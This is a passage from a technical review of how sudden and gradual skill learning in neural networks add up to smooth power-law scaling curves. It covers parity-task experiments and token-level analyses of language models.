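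$$T_q\approx\frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q}=\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\kappa_q}{p_q},\qquad \kappa_q=\frac{d_q}{s_q}.$$

The ratio $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity. It is large when the network has far to go or when the gradient barely points the right way, and it depends on what the network already knows. Their example is the function $x^8$, which is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square a number and only has to do so three times. At any moment, the network should learn the available quantum with the highest priority,

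$$\omega_q=\frac{p_q}{\kappa_q}.$$

The derivation treats $s_q$ as roughly constant while the network learns $q$. In a multiplicative task, $s_q$ varies widely because the gradient starts near zero and grows as the network learns the parts. The formula can still rank such skills if $\kappa_q$ includes the whole wait, but it doesn't explain what causes the wait or why it ends suddenly. The theory assumes that each skill is learned suddenly and derives the order in which skills are learned from that assumption.

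It also assumes plain gradient descent, without the competition that sign-based updates create.

### A composed task with two steps

To test the theory, Minniti and colleagues use a set of tasks called hierarchical sparse parity, arranged in trees. The answer to a root task is the parity of a few input bits whose positions are hidden. The answer to every other task is the NAND of its parent's answer and a parity of its own, which is false only when both are true. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the final answer, but no intermediate answers.

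Combining the parts by parity instead would turn each task into one larger parity, with no trace of the tree. NAND keeps the order of composition, and it also gives partial credit. If the network knows that one input is false, the answer must be true whatever the other input is. If the known input is true, the answer is a coin toss. The best possible average loss is therefore:

| Parts the network knows | Loss for NAND | Loss for parity |
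|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| One | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the $\pm1$ code, $\text{NAND}(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-a-b-1)$. It contains each part on its own as well as their product, so it is a kind of staircase.

In one run, the network learned 32 such tasks, each combining one private bit with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. In the one task that the paper follows in detail, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit, as the table predicts, and dropped again at around step 12,000, when the network learned the shared parity. The network got all 32 tasks exactly right at the best checkpoint, but only 28 at the end of the run.

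The plateau shows how much the network could predict at that stage, but not how it computed the answer, because a network that stored the same information in another form would have the same loss. The run also used Adam, so competition with the other tasks may have affected the timing.

### Parent first or child first

The same set of tasks can also be learned in a different order if the data change. In a two-level version with 16 roots and 32 children, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the data asked about a child compared with its parent. Three networks at each setting gave 96 parent-child pairs:

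| Child's frequency relative to parent | Pairs in which the child came first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The theory explains this by the two terms in the priority, complexity and demand. A child is more complex without its parent, but enough extra demand can make up for that. The network then learns the child directly as a separate task, without learning the parent first. A part can therefore be useful for a skill without being a strict prerequisite.

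Learning parent tasks before their children does not prove that the children reuse them. One reconstruction of the loss assumed that each child needed its parent, and another treated every task separately. At the lowest ratio, both gave the same curve, so the loss could not show which assumption was right. At the highest ratio, the reconstruction that treated tasks separately fitted better, with a median error of 0.070 bits compared with 0.136.

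In a deeper hierarchy with 60 tasks, learning time was almost inversely proportional to frequency, with an exponent of 0.98. After accounting for frequency, each extra level made learning take only about 1.14 times as long. The effect of depth was real but small in this experiment, and most of the order came from demand. (A version without any hierarchy, which the next section takes up, isolates that effect.)

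### Reading numbers aloud

In parity tasks, researchers know the parts in advance. Minniti and colleagues had to recover the parts of a different skill, writing numbers as English words. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers with one to six digits to turn, for example, 346 into "three hundred forty six". The model has to memorise the words for small numbers, but a few rules are enough to combine them.

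They saved the weights throughout training and measured how much each update helped each predicted word. They then approximated these measurements with a small set of components. Each was either on or off for a given prediction and had its own curve over training time. The version they chose had 13 components. Three did nearly all of their learning in the first saved interval, and the rest followed in groups between about steps 250 and 1,500.

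From these components they built a second model with 36% of the transformer's parameters. Given the correct preceding words, it predicted the same next word as the transformer 85% of the time. But small disagreements add up over the words of a number's name, and the second model produced the complete name correctly for 46% of unseen numbers, compared with 70% for the transformer.

The order of learning agreed with the theory. In a finer division into 22 components, those learned later tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network. The rank correlation between learning time and the ratio of demand to complexity was between −0.74 and −0.78, depending on how finely the measurements were divided. This support is limited because all the components came from one training run, and because the measure of complexity was a proxy that counted how many groups of weights an update involved and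 did not account for what the network had already learned.

The on-off description also misses much of the variation in the measurements. Its 13 components accounted for 45–53% of that variation, depending on the layer, while 13 components without the on-off restriction accounted for 75–79%. Some learning in this transformer may therefore be more gradual or more mixed than separate quanta allow.

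In the most practical experiment, the researchers reversed the procedure. They wrote a short program for naming numbers, split it into 20 steps, and trained a network built to follow those steps. They then used this network's internal results as extra training targets for an ordinary ten-layer transformer. The share of complete names the transformer got right rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. For numbers with a zero between other digits, such as 3002, the share rose from 61.7% to 89.0%.

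Rewarding the parts improved the finished skill, as it did for 16-bit parity, but here the benefit was better generalisation from few examples. The researchers have not yet reported a comparison with scrambled targets, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having the right parts. They also have not tried the method on natural language, where nobody has a program that lists the steps.

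## How many sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve

A network can learn each skill in a sudden jump and still have a smooth loss curve, because each jump lowers the loss only on the examples that need that skill. If a few skills are common and very many are rare, the jumps come at widely different times and most are tiny. If the skill frequencies follow a power law, the jumps add up to a power-law loss curve, whose exponent depends on how fast the skills get rarer.

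### From skill frequencies to a power law

As before, the skill of rank $j$ applies to a share $p_j=A\,j^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of the examples. Assume also that each example needs exactly one skill, and that every missing skill costs the same loss on its examples. A network that has learned the $K$ most common skills then still has this share of its initial loss:

$$\sum_{j>K}p_j\;\approx\;A\int_K^\infty x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dx\;=\;\frac{A}{\alpha}\,K^{-\alpha}.$$

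With $\alpha=0.6$ and an endless list of skills, a network that knows the first 10 still has 18% of its loss. Knowing the first 100 leaves 4.6%, and knowing the first 1,000 leaves 1.2%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the loss by about four.

The next step is to work out how $K$ grows with each resource. If emergence times are proportional to $1/p_j$, and so to $j^{\alpha+1}$, a network has learned about $K\propto T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills after training time $T$. Substituting this into the formula above gives

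$$L\propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The loss falls with the same exponent as the dataset grows if each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, because a dataset of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_j$ examples of skill $j$. If each skill takes up a fixed number of weights, then $K$ is proportional to the model size $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

Compute is the product of model size and training time, $C=N\times T$. Compute is wasted if the model has room for more skills than it has time to learn, or if training continues after the model has no room for more. The best split lets the last skill that fits emerge just before training ends. This requires $T\propto N^{\alpha+1}$, so $C\propto N^{\alpha+2}$ and the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$.

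| Limiting resource | Exponent | Value at $\alpha=0.6$ | Loss removed by ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time $T$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.375 | 58% |
| Data $D$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.375 | 58% |
| Model size $N$ | $\alpha$ | 0.6 | 75% |
| Compute $C$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$ | 0.23 | 41% |

The last column counts only loss that training can remove. With ten times the compute, the best plan at $\alpha=0.6$ is to make the model 2.4 times larger and train it 4.1 times longer.

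In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the data exponent for a learner that stores labelled items and fails only on items it has never seen. The probability that it has not seen item $j$ after $D$ examples is $(1-p_j)^D$, so its expected error is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^D$, which falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues added the exponents for model size and training steps by assuming that each skill requires a fixed amount of each. Nam and colleagues derived all three exponents from their solvable model, along with the exponent for compute and the constants in front of the power laws.

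The predicted loss curve depends on the assumed sizes and frequencies of the skills. When Minniti and colleagues let the skill of rank $j$ take up weights in proportion to $j^{\delta}$, the size exponent drops from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1+\delta)$, for example from 0.6 to 0.4 when $\delta=0.5$. In Hutter's formula, the error falls exponentially, as $e^{-D/M}$, if $M$ items are equally common. If the frequencies decrease exponentially, it falls roughly as $1/D$, which is still much faster than in most measured scaling laws.

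Minniti and colleagues show that a tree of skills can produce power-law frequencies even if the data don't start out with them. If each level of the tree has twice as many skills as the level above, and each of those skills is about a third as frequent, the frequencies follow a power law in rank with $\alpha\approx0.6$. The exponent depends only on how quickly the skills multiply compared with how quickly they get rarer.

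### Sudden and gradual skills give the same exponent

None of this required the skills to be sudden. Suppose only that the loss on skill $j$ is some decreasing function $\varphi$ of $p_jT$, so that a skill half as common takes twice as long but follows the same curve. Replacing the sum by an integral and substituting $u=p_jT$ gives

$$L(T)=\sum_j p_j\,\varphi(p_jT)\;\approx\;\frac{A^{1/(\alpha+1)}}{\alpha+1}\;T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\int_0^\infty u^{-1/(\alpha+1)}\,\varphi(u)\,du .$$

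The value of the integral differs between a vertical step, a logistic curve and the exponential curve of a single weight, but it changes only the height of the power law. We therefore can't tell from a measured power law whether skills arrive in jumps or improve gradually. To find out, we would have to look at the loss on each skill separately.

With a finite list of skills, the loss curve can depart from the predicted power law. Nam and colleagues found a clear departure when they simulated 50,000 skills at $\alpha=0.1$. At such a small $\alpha$, rare skills make up much of the total weight, and about a third of the weight of an endless list would lie beyond rank 50,000. The finite list leaves out that third, so on a log-log plot the loss falls faster than the power law as the network nears the end of the list.

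### When the steps blend

Whether the individual jumps are visible in the total loss depends on two lengths on a logarithmic time axis, the width of one skill's rise and the gap before the next skill starts. If every skill has the same abruptness ratio $\rho$ (the length of the rise from 5% to 95%, divided by the wait before it), each rise ends at $1+\rho$ times the moment it began. The next skill begins at $\big(\frac{K+1}{K}\big)^{\alpha+1}$ times the moment skill $K$ began. Skill $K$ therefore finishes before skill $K+1$ starts if

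$$\Big(\frac{K+1}{K}\Big)^{\alpha+1}>1+\rho .$$

Nam and colleagues state the same condition in terms of emergence and saturation times. The width stays the same for every skill, while the gap shrinks roughly as $(\alpha+1)/K$, so the condition fails beyond some rank. When $\rho$ is small, that rank is about $(\alpha+1)/\rho$. For $\alpha=0.6$:

| Abruptness ratio of each skill | Skills that finish before the next one starts |
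|---|---|
| 57 (a single weight) | none |
| 1.5 (two components, starting strength 0.001) | 1 |
| 0.54 (two components, starting strength 0.000001) | 3 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 80 |

With only five skills, the third row gives a loss curve that looks like a staircase. If time is measured in units of how long the first skill takes to reach half strength, the loss drops to about 40% of its initial value and stays there from time 1.2 to 2.4. It then drops to about 21% and stays there from 3.7 to 4.6. A third, very short plateau appears at 11% just after time 7, and the last two steps merge into one.

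The same model can be given an endless list of skills. Much later in training, when skill 100 is at half strength, skills 89 to 116 are all between 5% and 95% of full strength. With 28 skills rising at once, no single one causes a visible jump in the total.

Even perfectly vertical steps would become invisible, because they also shrink. When the network learns skill $K$, the remaining loss falls by a fraction of about $\alpha/K$, and the next skill follows after a further fraction $(\alpha+1)/K$ of the elapsed time. At $K=100$ and $\alpha=0.6$, this means steps of 0.6% at intervals of 1.6%. Nam and colleagues use these two fractions for a quick derivation of the time law, since dividing one by the other gives

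$$\frac{\Delta L/L}{\Delta T/T}\approx-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}.$$

The smoothing depends on skills being learned at widely different times. If all the skills were equally common and equally hard, they would emerge together and the total loss would follow a single S-curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes such a case, in which a hierarchy of equally likely rules generates the data. The error of deep convolutional networks follows a single S-curve as the number of training examples grows. It falls fastest at about $v\,m^L$ examples, where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ is the number of alternative rules per symbol and $L$ is the number of levels.

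Small initial weights make the steps easier to see because they lengthen the wait before each rise without changing the rise itself. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) find this pattern well beyond the solvable model. They consider any layer made of interchangeable units, such as neurons, attention heads or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Under mild conditions, the layer's output is approximately a quadratic function of its weights when the weights are close to zero. If the data also have a suitable shared structure, the strengths of the layer's directions follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competing species. Each strength grows in proportion to its size and then levels off.

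In this analysis, smaller initial weights spread the periods of rapid growth further apart, so the loss falls in steps. When many directions grow at once, the same equations give a loss that follows a power law in training time. The approximation leaves out much of an attention head, though. It includes only the value and output matrices, because the query and key matrices first matter at fourth order in the weights.

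### How the learning schedule changes the exponent

Two networks can learn the same skills in the same order and still have different scaling laws. If skill $j$ emerges at a time proportional to $j^s$, the number of learned skills grows as $T^{1/s}$, so

$$L\propto T^{-\alpha/s}\quad\text{and, at the best split of compute,}\quad L\propto C^{-\alpha/(s+1)} .$$

If a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, then $s=\alpha+1$, which gives the exponents in the first table. Liu and colleagues compare this with a model they call Domino, in which every skill takes the same time to learn and the network learns them one after another. In that model, $s=1$ and the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.6$, the time exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.375, so ten times as much training removes 75% of the loss instead of 58%.

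We can tell the two schedules apart without knowing $\alpha$ by comparing the exponents for training time and model size. The Domino schedule predicts that they are equal. If learning times are instead inversely proportional to frequency, the time exponent is smaller and equals the size exponent divided by one plus the size exponent.

A power law does not provide the large gaps in frequency that strict one-by-one learning needs, but the exponent survives anyway. In Liu and colleagues' Resource model, where skills share a limited update in proportion to their gradients, the unlearned part of skill $j$ is $u_j=e^{-p_jX}$. Here $X$ measures progress and is related to training time by

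$$\eta\,T=\sum_j\big(1-e^{-p_jX}\big)+N_0X .$$

A set of single weights under plain gradient flow would have the same values $u_j$ at time $X$, so the Resource model passes through the same states as gradient flow at a different speed. The loss falls as $X^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ in both cases. The sum in the formula is roughly the number of skills learned so far, which grows as $X^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Without the noise term $N_0$, the loss therefore falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, even though many neighbouring skills improve at the same time.

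The noise term grows in proportion to $X$, faster than the sum, so late in training it accounts for most of the elapsed time and the loss again follows the slower law, $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. By then the remaining gradients are small compared with the noise, and each skill's progress is again proportional to its own gradient, as under SGD. These equations imply that the exponent changes gradually from the first value to the second, so a fit to part of a run could give any value in between.

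Liu and colleagues trained networks with 300 hidden neurons on 500 parity tasks, using four settings of Adam, and measured how the loss fell between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For the settings that performed best, the exponents tended to lie between the predictions of the two schedules. The learning times that Michaud and colleagues measured also imply an exponent between the two. They grew as $p_j^{-0.81}$ at $\alpha=0.4$, which means $s\approx1.13$ and a time exponent of about 0.35, compared with 0.29 for learning times proportional to $1/p_j$ and 0.40 for the Domino schedule.

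### A proof for a network that must find its own directions

So far each skill has had its own weights from the start, or has simply been assumed to arrive at a certain time. Ren and colleagues prove that sharp transitions add up to a power law in a two-layer network that has to discover its skills. Their target is

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{P}a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x),\qquad a_j\propto j^{-\beta},\quad \beta>\tfrac12,$$

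where $x$ is a random vector with $d$ independent, normally distributed entries, and the hidden directions $v_j$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The function $\sigma$ is even and has an information exponent $k$ above 2, so each direction on its own already has a long search phase. The network has $m$ neurons that use the same $\sigma$, starts from very small weights, and trains both layers together with SGD on fresh examples.

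For $k=4$, a neuron's overlap with the direction it eventually matches grows as if the neuron had four components. The earlier search for a single direction followed the same pattern, but here the speed is proportional to $a_j$. Under gradient flow from a random start, the search takes a time of about $d/(8a_j)$. The loss hardly changes during the search and then drops by an amount proportional to $a_j^2$.

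For general $k$ and learning rate $\eta$, the network learns the direction of rank $j$ after about

$$T_j\sim\frac{j^{\beta}\,d^{\,k/2-1}}{\eta}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Once the network has learned the first $K$ directions, the remaining loss is proportional to $\sum_{j>K}j^{-2\beta}$, or about $K^{-(2\beta-1)}$. Together these give

$$L\propto T^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$$

until the network runs out of neurons. With $m$ neurons it can learn roughly $m$ directions, so the loss levels off at about $m^{-(2\beta-1)}$.

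Setting $2\beta=\alpha+1$ gives direction $j$ the same weight in the loss as skill $j$ had, so the two models can be compared. At $\alpha=0.6$ the size exponent is again 0.6, but the time exponent is 0.75, twice the earlier value. It is larger because a weak direction contributes $a_j^2$ to the loss but has its gradient reduced only in proportion to $a_j$, so the network learns it relatively early. For a rare skill, the share of the loss and the gradient are both reduced in proportion to $p_j$. In the notation used above, $s$ is $(\alpha+1)/2$ instead of $\alpha+1$.

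| Learning schedule | Time to learn skill $j$ | Time exponent at $\alpha=0.6$ | Compute exponent at $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse to frequency | $j^{\alpha+1}$ | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| Equal time per skill | $j$ | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Weak directions, fixed learning rate | $j^{(\alpha+1)/2}$ | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The advantage disappears when the learning rate has to suit the budget. Gradient noise can drown out a weak direction, so SGD needs smaller steps to find weaker directions. If $\eta$ is proportional to the strength of the weakest direction that the run is meant to reach, the number of examples needed for direction $j$ grows as $j^{2\beta}$. The loss then falls as the number of examples to the power $-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)$. The magnitude of this exponent is the familiar $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.375.

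The proof requires that the directions be orthogonal, that the inputs be normally distributed, and that the number of directions grow only as a small power of $d$. The strengths do not completely determine the order of learning, because the time to learn a direction also depends on how much the closest neuron happens to overlap with it at the start. If two directions have similar strengths, the weaker one can therefore be learned first.

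Simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. Ren and colleagues used 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, far more than the proof covers, with $\beta=0.8$ and gradient descent on the average loss. Across networks of different widths, the best loss for a given amount of compute fell slightly faster as compute grew than the predicted power of 1/3. They attribute the difference to the finite number of directions.

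Related work drops some of these conditions. The theorem excludes quadratic neurons, whose information exponent is 2, but *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) also finds a power-law loss curve when SGD trains a quadratic network on a target with smoothly decreasing strengths. For two-layer networks, *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) attributes plateaus, the one-by-one appearance of features and the scaling law to a single mechanism.

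*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result about dataset size for a target with several layers. The target's hidden features are polynomials of degree $q$ in the input, and it combines their squares with weights $a_i$ that decrease as a power law. Noise hides feature $i$ until the number of examples passes about $d^q/a_i^2$, so a feature with a tenth of the weight needs a hundred times as much data. Summing the missing features again gives the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, if $a_i^2\propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and $\alpha>0$.

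Their method extracts the features from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data, so the result doesn't establish that gradient descent has the same thresholds. The thresholds are also sharp only in the limit of many dimensions. Their experiments show that at realistic sizes each one is already somewhat blurred before the gains are summed, which adds to the smoothness.

### Tests on parity tasks

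Parity tasks allow a direct check, because the loss on each task can be plotted next to the total loss. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment with 500 tasks, the total loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power of training time, data and model size, even though the loss on individual tasks dropped suddenly.

Minniti and colleagues measured the smoothing in their run on 64 two-bit parities, a flat version of their hierarchical data in which no task builds on another. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned all 64 tasks by step 13,700. The drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop for a single task. In two further runs with new initial weights, the network learned 63 and 62 of the tasks within 20,000 steps.

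This run shows smoothing but cannot test the exponents, because the task frequencies were proportional to one over the rank. That corresponds to $\alpha=0$, where the formula $K^{-\alpha}$ does not describe a falling loss. To test the exponents, Minniti and colleagues trained separate networks on tasks arranged in trees, with three prescribed values of $\alpha$. The size experiments used 504 tasks and networks of ten widths, from 8 to 512 neurons per layer. The data experiments used 4,088 tasks and followed one large network per value of $\alpha$ as it saw more fresh examples.

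| $\alpha$ (predicted size exponent) | Fitted size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent | Earlier half of the data fit | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The fitted size exponents are within 6% of the predictions, which is good agreement for a theory with no adjustable exponent, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, some networks temporarily forgot tasks late in training. For the largest $\alpha$, Minniti and colleagues avoided this by using earlier checkpoints for three of the ten widths, a rule they chose after seeing the failures. Second, the trees are shallow, so the task frequencies follow a power law only over a limited range. At $\alpha=0.2$, half of all the questions concern the 256 tasks on the lowest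 level, which are all equally common.

The data exponents differ from the predictions by 10% to 27%, and the fits depend heavily on which part of the run they cover. The loss curves start with a shallow plateau and flatten again at the end, so Minniti and colleagues fitted only the stretch between. When they split that stretch in two, the first half was steeper than predicted in all three runs and the second half was shallower. For $\alpha=0.339$, the exponent fell from 0.434 in the first half to 0.116 in the second, although each half covered only about a doubling of the data. The exponent fitted to the whole stretch averages over a curve whose slope changes, so its closeness to the prediction is weak evidence for a power law in data.

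## Does the loss of language models break up into sudden gains?

Because sudden and gradual gains can add up to the same smooth curve, researchers have to split a language model's loss into parts to see which kind of gain the model makes. Ordinary text has no control bits to mark the skill each example needs, so they have instead split the loss by token (a word or word piece that the model predicts), by direction of movement in the weights, and by test task. They have found many changes that look sudden, but they have not shown that these changes account for the whole drop in loss.

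### Curves for single tokens

In an early attempt, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several.

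These terms make the theory hard to refute, because a sharp curve counts as monogenic and a smooth one as polygenic. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that predicting most tokens depends on many hidden quanta. The sharp curves are also uncertain evidence because there was only one training run per model size, so a jump between two sizes could be chance variation between runs.

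In the parity data, the losses form two clusters because a network has either solved a task or not, whereas Pythia's token losses don't cluster this way. Losses near zero are by far the most common, but tokens with losses around 5 to 10 bits contribute most of the average. This doesn't rule out quanta, since some tokens would be harder to predict than others even for a perfect model.

### Looking for quanta in the gradients

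Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the quanta. If a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. They computed these gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, measured the angle between each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups. With 400 groups, many made sense. One contained tokens that continued numerical sequences, although the numbers differed. Most groups contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

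The sizes of the groups gave a rough test of the theory. Pythia's loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent α of 0.083, so the skill of rank $k$ should occur with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the group sizes fell as $k^{-1.24}$, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that exponent at 0.2 or more. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. A model ten times larger would remove 9% of the reducible loss if $\alpha$ were 0.04 and 64% if it were 0.44, so the agreement only weakly supports the theory.

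A deeper problem is that the method assumes the network contains discrete skills. The algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not such skills exist, and it puts each token in exactly one group even though most tokens seem to need several skills. Michaud and colleagues also used only tokens that the model already predicted confidently and correctly. These tokens contribute very little to the average loss, so the groups can't be used to identify which missing skills account for the rest.

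### Learning times in larger models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea more directly, in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their main run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They fitted an S-curve to the loss on each validation token,

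$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the token's learning time, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, and a larger $\lambda_i$ means a sharper drop. The example tokens they compared across three runs with different random seeds dropped at similar times in each, so chance alone does not explain those drops.

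The number of tokens learned at a given time fell over training, approximately as a power law. Wang, Yang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with one average drop, shifted to that token's learning time. The sum of these drops closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell. Summing the original fitted curves would have produced a match almost automatically, because the total loss is the average of the token losses. Using the same drop for every token is a stricter test because it discards the differences in height and width. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training time.

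The shape of the drops does not quite fit the solvable model of many skills. In that model, a skill that emerges ten times later also rises ten times more slowly. Here early and late drops looked alike after a shift in time, without stretching, so late tokens would have a smaller abruptness ratio than early ones.

A wide S-curve can describe gradual improvement, so a good fit alone does not show that the model learned a token suddenly. Each fit also allows only one transition, so it can miss smaller gains on a polygenic token. Even a sudden gain on a token does not show that the model learned a single skill. As Minniti and colleagues point out, a sudden change on one task could come from a single new computation or from several partial ones.

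Wang, Yang and colleagues also used the learning times to give more weight to samples with many tokens due to be learned in a chosen stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This supports the learning times as a guide to what a model is ready to learn, although gradual learning could also produce useful differences in timing.

### Breakthroughs hidden inside a single token

A token that draws on several skills can have a smooth loss curve even if each skill arrives suddenly. To separate the skills, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each example's loss by direction in weight space. For an example $x$ and a set of directions $b$ at right angles to one another, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

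$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. Summing the product of these factors over time gives each example one curve per direction. (The full method also corrects for curvature.) The directions were those in which the total loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, and an algorithm then grouped examples with similar curves.

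They first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions of the answer, but not the cases that require carrying a 1. At most about half of the examples in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of the examples in one group did.

In this experiment, 35.5% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. This figure counts groups, not examples, and it is weak evidence of abruptness. A breakthrough starts, by definition, when the curve accelerates most, and it counts as hidden if that moment comes, on average, after the total loss has levelled off at step 1,000. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so a late change can meet this definition even if it is gradual. The evidence for sharpness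 comes from the plotted curves.

Kangaslahti and her co-authors also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, similar-looking phrases that did not rename a noun moved the opposite way, so a change that helped with one construction temporarily hurt the other.

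These opposite movements make the results harder to interpret. For each direction, the researchers removed the tokens whose loss rose along it, about half on average. The remaining curves show gains that may be partly canceled by increases in loss on other tokens or along other directions. The method shows that a smooth curve for one token can contain changes at distinct times, but it doesn't show that each direction is a skill, and the researchers note that a direction may mix several concepts.

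### The order in which abilities appear

Researchers can avoid having to discover skills by choosing test tasks in advance. For *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain several operations. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. They followed ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

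The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder and composite tasks. The average rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81. Tasks that a model never learned went into one group at the end, which may raise the correlation between models that fail the same hard tasks. The agreement dropped substantially when emergence was instead defined as reaching a fixed fraction of a model's own best accuracy.

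Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts, as one would expect if a model builds skills from other skills. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. Liu, Sun and colleagues could also predict a composite's accuracy curve from tasks with similar internal representations, but the predictions were less accurate when they used only simple tasks, so a composite's timing can't be fully predicted from its simple parts.

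Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed part of these data and argues that the order depends heavily on how one measures it. If the loss on a task falls as $L_\infty+Cx^{-\gamma}$ with the amount of training $x$, it crosses a threshold $\varepsilon$ at

$$x=\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon-L_\infty}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

If a task emerges when its loss falls below a threshold, changing only the threshold can change which of two tasks emerges first, even if both losses fall gradually. Suppose the loss is $0.2+x^{-1/2}$ on task A and $2x^{-1/2}$ on task B. With a threshold of 0.5, A emerges first, at $x \approx 11$ compared with $x = 16$ for B. With a threshold of 0.3, B emerges first, at $x \approx 44$ compared with $x = 100$ for A, because A's loss is close to its floor of 0.2.

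Task dependence is a second source of order. Wang asked whether models agree more often on the order in which they learn a composite task and its own parts than on the order in which they learn that composite and unrelated simple tasks. The public data covered four models, and the main analysis used 29 tasks. When order was measured by average accuracy over training, agreement was 2.9 percentage points higher for the composite's own parts, with a resampling range from −3.5 to 9.3. When order was measured by the moment of steepest improvement, agreement was 6.8 points lower for those parts. Much of the apparent curriculum may therefore arise because composites are harder in general.

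The tasks themselves also had problems. Parts crossed the threshold no later than their composites in 63–69% of comparisons if ties count in favour of the theory, but in only 25–28% without ties. Many of the reversals, where the composite crossed first, involved simple tasks with stricter answer formats. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81% on giving the first letter of a word in capitals but 7% on giving the first letter alone. Some composites, such as changing a single letter to lower case and then reversing it, were not really composite.

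The reanalysis weakens the evidence that parts must come first, but four models are too few to reject that claim. Even a perfectly stable order would not show that skills arrive suddenly, because skills learned gradually, but with different frequencies, would also pass a threshold in a predictable order.

### Gradual learning along many directions

Power laws can also arise without any sudden skills. One explanation, which Wang's paper restates, treats the network as a linear model with fixed features. Its error then splits into independent directions, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate $\lambda_j$. If direction $j$ carries a share $w_j$ of the initial loss,

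$$L(t)=L(0)\sum_j w_j\,e^{-2\lambda_jt}.$$

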